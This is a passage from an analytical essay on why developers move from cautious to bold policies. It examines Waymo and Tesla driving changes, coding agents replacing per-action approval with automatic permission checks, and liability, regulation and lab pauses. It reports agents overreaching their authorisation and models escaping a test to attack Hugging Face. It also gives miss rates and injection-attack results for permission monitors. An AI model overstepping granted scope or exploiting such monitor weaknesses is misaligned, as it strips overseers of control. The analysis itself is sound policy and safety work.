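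Single incidents don't settle the matter either. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins blamed the new style when a Waymo drove past a red light into a police standoff, but offered no evidence of a connection. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The agency noted that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and that Waymo had reported minor injuries. Its account doesn't suggest that a car with more cautious driving software would have stopped in time.

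### Tesla's Mad Max profile

Tesla let its customers choose how boldly the car drives. In October 2025, it added a profile called Mad Max to Full Self-Driving, promising "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* notes that Tesla had offered a mode of the same name in 2018. Soon after the 2025 release, there were reports of cars in the new mode rolling through stop signs and exceeding speed limits.

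Tesla also helped advertise the mode's boldness. According to Shepardson's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*, the company reposted a social media message that praised the car for weaving through traffic at great speed and recommended the mode to anyone running late.

NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws. A Tesla owner who picks Mad Max may therefore pay the speeding fine, whereas Waymo owns its cars and has no driver to blame. If Tesla also expects to pay a smaller share of the cost of a crash than Waymo does, a bold mode needs to earn less extra profit to be worthwhile.

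Pedestrians and other drivers share the risk of Tesla's Mad Max profile without having agreed to it. But Tesla added this bold policy without removing the more cautious ones, so owners can still choose a calmer profile.

NHTSA's request for information was not a finding of fault. Earlier that month, the agency had opened a separate, wider investigation covering 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports concern Full Self-Driving in general, so they are not evidence of what Mad Max did.

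### Waymo and the school buses

One of Waymo's failures involved software that prioritized keeping traffic moving over staying stopped. The company explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for its school-bus recall. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new software, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

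This resembles Ludwick's example of the delivery truck, and the timing also fits, since police stopped the car in San Bruno that same month. But Waymo wrote that the feature existed before the fault, and that the new prediction method had triggered the fault. The filing does not mention the effort to make the cars more assertive. The two changes may have come from the same programme or been unrelated.

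Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions between September 25 and November 14, 2025. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Engineers installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and November 17, and Waymo filed the recall in December.

By then, Austin's school district had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so. Waymo declined to suspend service, saying it believed its software fixes were enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

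The incidents continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating cases in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months later. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

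That doesn't show the fix did nothing, because the period after it was longer. Suppose there were ten incidents a month for two months before a fix and five a month for six months after it. Then 30 of the 50 incidents would come after the fix, even though it halved the rate.

Not all the violations were the software's fault. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in at least one case, a remote operator in Michigan had misidentified a school bus. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

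### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble on freeways lasted longer and led to a ban. Six times in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second error looks more like misplaced caution than boldness.

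Part of the remedy was to make the car slow down whenever it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This limits the extra caution to the places that need it, but doesn't help when the car fails to recognise the zone. Waymo began to resume freeway service on June 25. Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between October 1 and November 6, and three more cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on November 9. Another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

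California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* points out that Waymo then halted freeway rides in every market, though the order applied only to California. Waymo stressed that the incidents near Burlingame had caused no collisions or injuries.

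On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls. The first covers closed freeway lanes, and for now Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while engineers work on a lasting fix. The second covers junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that problem on November 6.

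Press reports give different numbers of vehicles for these actions, mainly because they mix up the filings.

| Action | Date | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Recall, flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 |
| Recall, freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 |
| Recall query, stopped school buses | November 2026 | 2,895 |
| Recall, closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 |
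| Recall, traffic directed by hand | November 2026 | 4,488 |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. That figure comes from the June filing, which covered only cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall documents list 4,488 vehicles, including sixth-generation cars. The school-bus figures differ because the 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles and the later query covers 2,895.

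No source links the freeway failures to the 2025 change in driving style. Either assertiveness or a misreading of the situation could explain why the car tried to pass the highway patrol.

### Motive, rivals and correction

Waymo's own explanation is good evidence that caution was limiting its business. Ludwick said the company needed more assertive cars to grow, and at least one customer now buys rides she used to avoid. This supports the premise that a developer can gain by moving away from a cautious policy.

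Money may not have been Waymo's only motive for making its cars more assertive. A taxi stuck behind a truck annoys its passenger, the drivers behind it and the city, so more assertive driving can please all of them. The caution that Waymo removed may have included a real safety margin as well as behavior that protected nobody. Waymo could investigate this by comparing injuries per mile on the same streets before and after each software release.

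Waymo's decisions about where to drive are also mixed evidence. It kept its taxis near Austin's schools during the hours when the district wanted them gone. But its safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents in May, and in November the company stopped freeway rides in states that had not ordered it to. A firm interested only in that month's fares would have kept driving on freeways, but one that cared little about the danger might still have stopped to protect its permits.

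There is much less evidence about the role of rivals. Neither Ludwick's explanation nor Tesla's promotion of Mad Max mentioned a competing company. The passenger compared Waymo with Uber, so Waymo may have had to match human drivers, but even a company with no competitors would want customers who are going downtown. Tesla first offered a Mad Max mode in 2018, so the 2025 version is weak evidence that Tesla was responding to a recent rival. Better evidence would be a company making its cars more assertive sooner in cities where another firm's robotaxis had arrived.

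Regulators forced some corrections, but these dealt with particular mistakes and particular roads, and none required Waymo to return to its polite style. The mistakes were also easier to notice than a slight rise in the chance of a very rare crash, because witnesses can see a car pass a stopped school bus or drive between traffic cones.

Even visible mistakes took time to correct. Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school-bus incident of September 2025 and the end of the software update. Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. If each car drives as far as Waymo's cars did in late 2025, that fleet would cover about 100 million miles in eight weeks.

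## Coding agents: how users and developers moved away from step-by-step approval

People can make a coding agent, such as Cursor's Composer, bolder just by approving its requests without reading them, much as a Tesla owner can make the car drive more boldly by picking a different profile. Anthropic's Claude Code is the best-documented case. It used to ask the user before nearly every action that could change something. Many users stopped reading these requests or switched them off, and in August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the requests with an automatic check by default.

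The move away from step-by-step approval is only a partial analogy for the split between bold and cautious policies. The same model can run with or without step-by-step approval, and the difference is how freely it may act. The change is also easy to reverse. A Claude Code user can press a keyboard shortcut to go back to approving each action, whereas a customer who receives a bold policy can't retrain it.

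### Asking before every command

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, Claude Code's earlier default let it read a project's files freely but required approval to edit a file or run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative" and says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. The interruptions were most disruptive on long tasks, where an agent also gains most from trying things out.

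Experienced users chose to skip step-by-step approval more often than new users did. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Growing trust may explain only part of this difference. According to a passage of the study reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), some people may have wanted more freedom from the start and needed time to set it up. People who disliked working with an autonomous agent may also have left before their 750th session.

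Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Stepping in works when the agent has misunderstood the task, but it is too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong folder.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, users approved 97% of the requests they saw, and 25% of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. Half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

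A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands if 98% were harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic notes that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do object to some proposals. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, and the number of dangerous commands they approved can't be determined from this comparison.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among the others.

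Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, put similar questions to 107 practitioners. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". But 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

Some approval requests are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative approval requests contributed to 31. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

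### How the automatic check works

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. In this mode, a separate model instead of the user decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which users can review through version control.
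2. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a quick first pass that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first pass flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons before deciding.
4. If the model still objects, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

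This is selective caution, like the caution SafeExplorer applies when a robot is about to fall. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

Anthropic accepted a somewhat less safe check in exchange for far fewer false alarms when it added the second pass. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate with the second pass could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

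In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. It was meant for people who would otherwise skip approvals, and for tasks where careful review wasn't worth the effort.

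Five months later, Anthropic made the check the default for individual and team subscribers. The change applied automatically to people who had never chosen a setting and so were still answering requests under the old default. Those who had chosen another default, such as turning approvals off, kept it, though some saw a one-time invitation to switch. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

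### Anthropic's evidence for the new default

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the idea that people stop paying attention.

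The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. If they had reviewed everything the check approved, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer whose own data is at risk might do better. People also did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where participants from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and participants reviewed the other ten, blocking 53.9% of the overreach.

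Overreach was common in Yan's simulation, and the approval requests described it in plain language. In Anthropic's experiment, people had to notice one bad command in a long run of routine ones. Real coding sessions are probably closer to Anthropic's experiment, but the difference between the two studies suggests that approval requests work better when they are few and easy to understand. The overreach in Yan's simulation was also milder. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was a reasonable thing to allow.

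The check's effect on a user's safety depends on how careful that user was before. The testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through. A user that inattentive could give the agent nearly eight times as much work under the check before the same number of dangerous commands got through. But if a user used to catch 95% of them, more than twice as many would get through under the check for the same amount of work.

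Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so the comparison could be different across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 63 manual sessions per million and 72 auto-mode sessions per million, even though it made up a smaller share of the flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode has the lower rate of harm only if Anthropic's systems flag its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Auto mode was also optional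 at the time, so its users may have differed from other users in skill or in the work they did.

Among business customers that had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This figure has the same problem, because teams and engineers who were already producing more may have adopted auto mode sooner. More changes are not always an improvement, either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or harder to maintain.

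Anthropic also commissioned tests from two outside firms. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack coding agents with instructions hidden in material they read, and none of its 720 attempts worked against the Claude models in auto mode. But with approvals off and no check, only 0.09% worked against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Simon Willison (2026), an independent programmer who had predicted a disaster caused by such attacks, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Apollo Research wrote artificial attacks aimed at the check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

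### Ambiguous requests

The check performs much worse when users leave the limits of a task unstated. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as clearing out old files. The check let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it never examines edits inside the project folder, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70% of those that went too far. Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different work.

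Yang, Zhou and colleagues later used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Agent | Overreaching actions it attempted | Share its check let through | Share let through once the request stated the limits | Permitted actions its check blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
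| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 8% | 37% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 20–26% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 31% |

With the original requests, none of the checks blocked overreaching actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones. The checks were also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 actions through Claude Code's check three times, it allowed 13, then 10, then 16.

The checks mostly lacked information. In 132 of the 143 overreaching actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without telling it to leave colleagues' files alone. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help, but when the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated in the request, none of them attempted an overreaching action.

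A person has information that the checks lack, such as which files belong to a colleague. Step-by-step approval can therefore be the better safeguard for ambiguous tasks, if the user reads the request. Neither study tested people on these tasks, so nobody knows how many of the checks' mistakes a person would have caught.

### What rival products do by default

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users much like Anthropic's. Frustrated by constant requests for approval, some gave Codex full access to their computers, and others let it run any command that began with "python".

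Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. The automatic reviewer judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need to leave the sandbox, and each would interrupt the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex finds safer alternatives for four of those seven, so the user is interrupted three times. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the feature changes who reviews a request but not the sandbox's limits.

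OpenAI was slower than its rivals to change the default. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of five commercial agents, found that OpenAI's automatic reviewer was off by default in mid-2026. In August, OpenAI retired a stricter setting that asked for approval before every command that changed anything, according to the blog post *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026).

Cursor had made automatic review the default by June 23, more than seven weeks before Anthropic's change, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends automatic review as the safest useful setup for most people, but Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls it "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

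Cursor also steered existing users towards automatic review. When the agent asked to run a command, the request included a pre-ticked box that enabled it. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* explains that approving the command without unticking the box also changed the setting for future commands. In *Run mode not respected*, Paul_Boudreaux complained that this violated users' consent. The reply called the box "an intentional nudge".

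The industry hasn't settled on one level of protection. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that their safety controls ranged from almost none to several layers.

Rivalry may have sped up these changes, since three competitors introduced automatic review within a few months. But they faced the same complaints from users and might have made the same changes independently. In its announcement, Anthropic competed on safety as well as speed by comparing its resistance to hidden instructions with Codex's. This suggests that firms were not simply racing to win customers by dropping precautions.

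### A lost safeguard or a better one

Anthropic had a clear commercial reason to end step-by-step approval. Its announcement of auto mode says the feature makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, calls human review "the bottleneck" when sessions run for hours or in parallel. The Decoder reports that the company has also argued against rules that would require approval for every action. Anthropic also produced or paid for most of the evidence that step-by-step approval had failed as a safeguard.

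An independent finding in *How Agents Ask for Permission* strengthens this suspicion. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The chatbot had no setting that would make Claude always ask. Claude Code users at least receive a notice and can switch back.

Many users, however, were already approving requests without reading them closely. Both independent surveys found this to be widespread, and OpenAI described the same behaviour among users of a rival product. For people who approve every request, or who would otherwise turn approvals off, the check gives the agent more freedom than constant requests did and probably also prevents more harm.

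The overall effect of the change depends on the mix of users and tasks. Suppose careful users catch 90% of dangerous actions and everyone else catches 5%. A check that catches 83%, as Anthropic's did in March, stops more in total than manual approval unless over 92% of users are careful. On ambiguous tasks, where Claude Code's check caught only 46%, manual approval is better once about 48% of users are careful. In both cases, careful users lose protection unless they switch back to manual approval.

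A sandbox, which sets fixed limits on files and network access, is an alternative to asking the user or a model for approval. When auto mode first appeared, Willison wrote that he would rather have a sandbox by default because he trusted it more than a model's judgement. Anthropic objects that a sandbox needs new settings for each new capability and breaks tasks that require the network. Codex combines a sandbox with a model reviewer, though its reviewer did worst on the ambiguous tasks.

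A randomised trial would be a fairer test than Anthropic's comparisons. The company could randomly assign new users to one default or the other and count serious accidents per finished task. It should keep users who tire of approval requests and turn them off in the manual approval group, because that default contributed to any accidents that follow.

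## What could make developers keep the cautious policy

A developer has a financial reason to switch to the bold policy when the extra profit exceeds what it expects to pay for the added harm. Courts and insurers can raise that amount. Regulators can forbid the switch or make it less profitable, and an agreement among developers can stop rivals from taking a cautious developer's customers. A developer's own promise to stay cautious doesn't change the extra profit or the expected payment unless the developer loses something by breaking it.

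### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make a firm pay for harm to people who never bought its product, the harm that customers' choices do least to prevent. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for reducing them. The study calls this mismatch a form of moral hazard, because the people best placed to prevent the harm are not the ones most exposed to it.

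Bankruptcy limits how much a court can make a developer pay for an accident. In the earlier example, with a gain of $50 million a year and a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident, a developer would have no reason to switch to the bold policy only if it expected to pay for at least half of the harm. The firm's $10 billion would cover a tenth.

Compulsory insurance could make up the difference. Suppose the law requires $50 billion of cover and the insurer charges the payout it expects. The switch then adds

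0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million

to the yearly premium. The developer also still risks its own $10 billion, which adds another $10 million in expected losses. The switch now costs $60 million a year and earns $50 million.

This works only if the insurer charges more for the bold policy. If the premium is the same for both, switching still costs the developer only $10 million. Insurance can even weaken the incentive to be careful, because a firm that could have paid for a $5 billion accident no longer has to once it is insured. To set the right premium, the insurer has to estimate the same rare risk that the developer struggles to measure. The insurer might find it easier to add a condition to the contract, such as paying only if the developer was running the version the insurer had examined.

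Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Munich Re and Armilla sell cover against AI systems performing worse than promised, but a bold policy can perform as promised until it causes a disaster.

The US Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, offers another model. If an accident at a large reactor causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors contribute to the cost. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to object when a rival switched to a bold policy.

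Proving that the bold policy caused an accident can be as hard as collecting the money. Suppose a district has 10 collisions a year with cautious robots and would have 15 with bold ones. The bold policy would then cause five extra collisions, but the totals don't identify them. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and for each victim the probability based on these totals is only one in three. The robot's recordings might settle individual cases. If the developer kept a copy of the cautious policy, an expert could run it on the sensor data from just before a collision to see whether it would have taken the same road.

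The European Union has made such claims easier to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects even without negligence. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It covers injuries and damage to private property, so it would help a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot but not a company whose coding agent deleted its database.

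The directive also provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A victim therefore can't win just by showing that the developer had a more cautious policy available. In many US states, by contrast, victims can argue that a product was defective because the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. A cautious policy that the developer had trained and then shelved would be good evidence that such a design existed. This raises the expected cost of switching to the bold policy, but it also gives developers a reason never to train the cautious one.

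### Rules on which version a developer may deploy

A regulator that wanted to require the cautious policy would have to define it by something measurable. Average performance won't work, since the bold robot in the maze example had a lower average cost than the cautious one. A limit on the worst cases is better, but the regulator has to decide how rare those cases should be. If a forklift is in the yard on one trip in 10,000, the worst 5% of crossings cost only

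2 + 360 × 0.0001 = 2.04

on average, and the bold robot easily meets a limit of 5. A limit on the worst one in 10,000 crossings would stop it, because every crossing in that group costs 20. But a regulator who relied on ordinary trips would need about 30,000 crossings to have a 95% chance of seeing even one collision.

The regulator could get an answer sooner by staging the hazards and running the old and new versions of the robot through the same 200 blocked yards. If the old version has two collisions and the new one has 20, the new version is clearly bolder, even if nobody knows how often real yards are blocked.

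A regulator can also control changes to a product, as happens under US medical device law. A manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan of future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking authorisation again.

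The same approach could keep updates from gradually weakening a cautious policy. A regulator could let the delivery company improve its maps whenever it likes but require permission to raise the cost limit from 5 to 20. A developer that releases an update every five hours would need advance approval for nearly all its changes. However, device law requires only reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, not the safest version the manufacturer could build, and a bold policy might meet that standard.

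Rules for the most advanced AI models have often relied on a simpler measure, the amount of computing used in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, needs so much computing and energy that regulators can track which companies are scaling it up, and that its scale roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. But Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that later stages, such as training a model to reason, turn computing into capability at different rates.

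Efficient training weakens the measure further. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that each, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Even an exact count of operations would not distinguish a bold policy from a cautious one, because a developer can train both on the same experience with about the same amount of computing.

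### Promises that a company can change

Companies have made their own commitments, some with explicit exceptions for competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could already have changed the risk the public faces. It promises that before adjusting its requirements, it will confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

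Those conditions make the clause narrower than a promise to match any rival. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could free all the others from their commitments. If one firm out of five underestimated the danger and switched to the bold policy, the other four could each cite that switch and argue that they were adding little to the overall risk.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true of a pause in all development, but the argument is weaker for a product that is only slightly more cautious, because the firm selling it stays in the market. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and the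 organisers cited the February decision as one reason.

Both companies have nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Preparedness Framework's critical threshold for cyberattack abilities. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

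The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI's business. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, describes reports that investors were disappointed with the company's quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, while Anthropic had disclosed more than $11.5 billion. A firm that always put competition first probably wouldn't have stopped then. But Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones. Some online commenters suspected that a company could also cite safety to explain a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is really for safety.

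Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This is some evidence that investors don't always punish restraint, but it is only one morning's trading in a newly listed company. The price may also have been affected by weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

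Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new advanced model to help build its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and the race with other laboratories. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

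Neither company has promised to keep any particular cautious policy in its products. OpenAI's *Our principles* says that the company will update its positions as it learns more and will be open about when and why it does. This openness makes it harder to change a policy quietly, because customers, employees and journalists can object, but the company can still make any change it is willing to defend in public.

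### Limits that rivals share

A joint limit directly addresses developers' fear of losing customers to a bolder rival. Leading developers asked for one throughout the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that the companies might find it hard to agree.

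OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could go past each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories are not left behind. OpenAI says that its pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

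OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common yardstick. To calculate it, a tester gives a pretrained model some text and records the probability, p, that the model assigned to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p, and

perplexity = e^L.

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, L is about 2.08 and the perplexity is 8, the same as for a random guess among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

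Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to 凤凰网科技, loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

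Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

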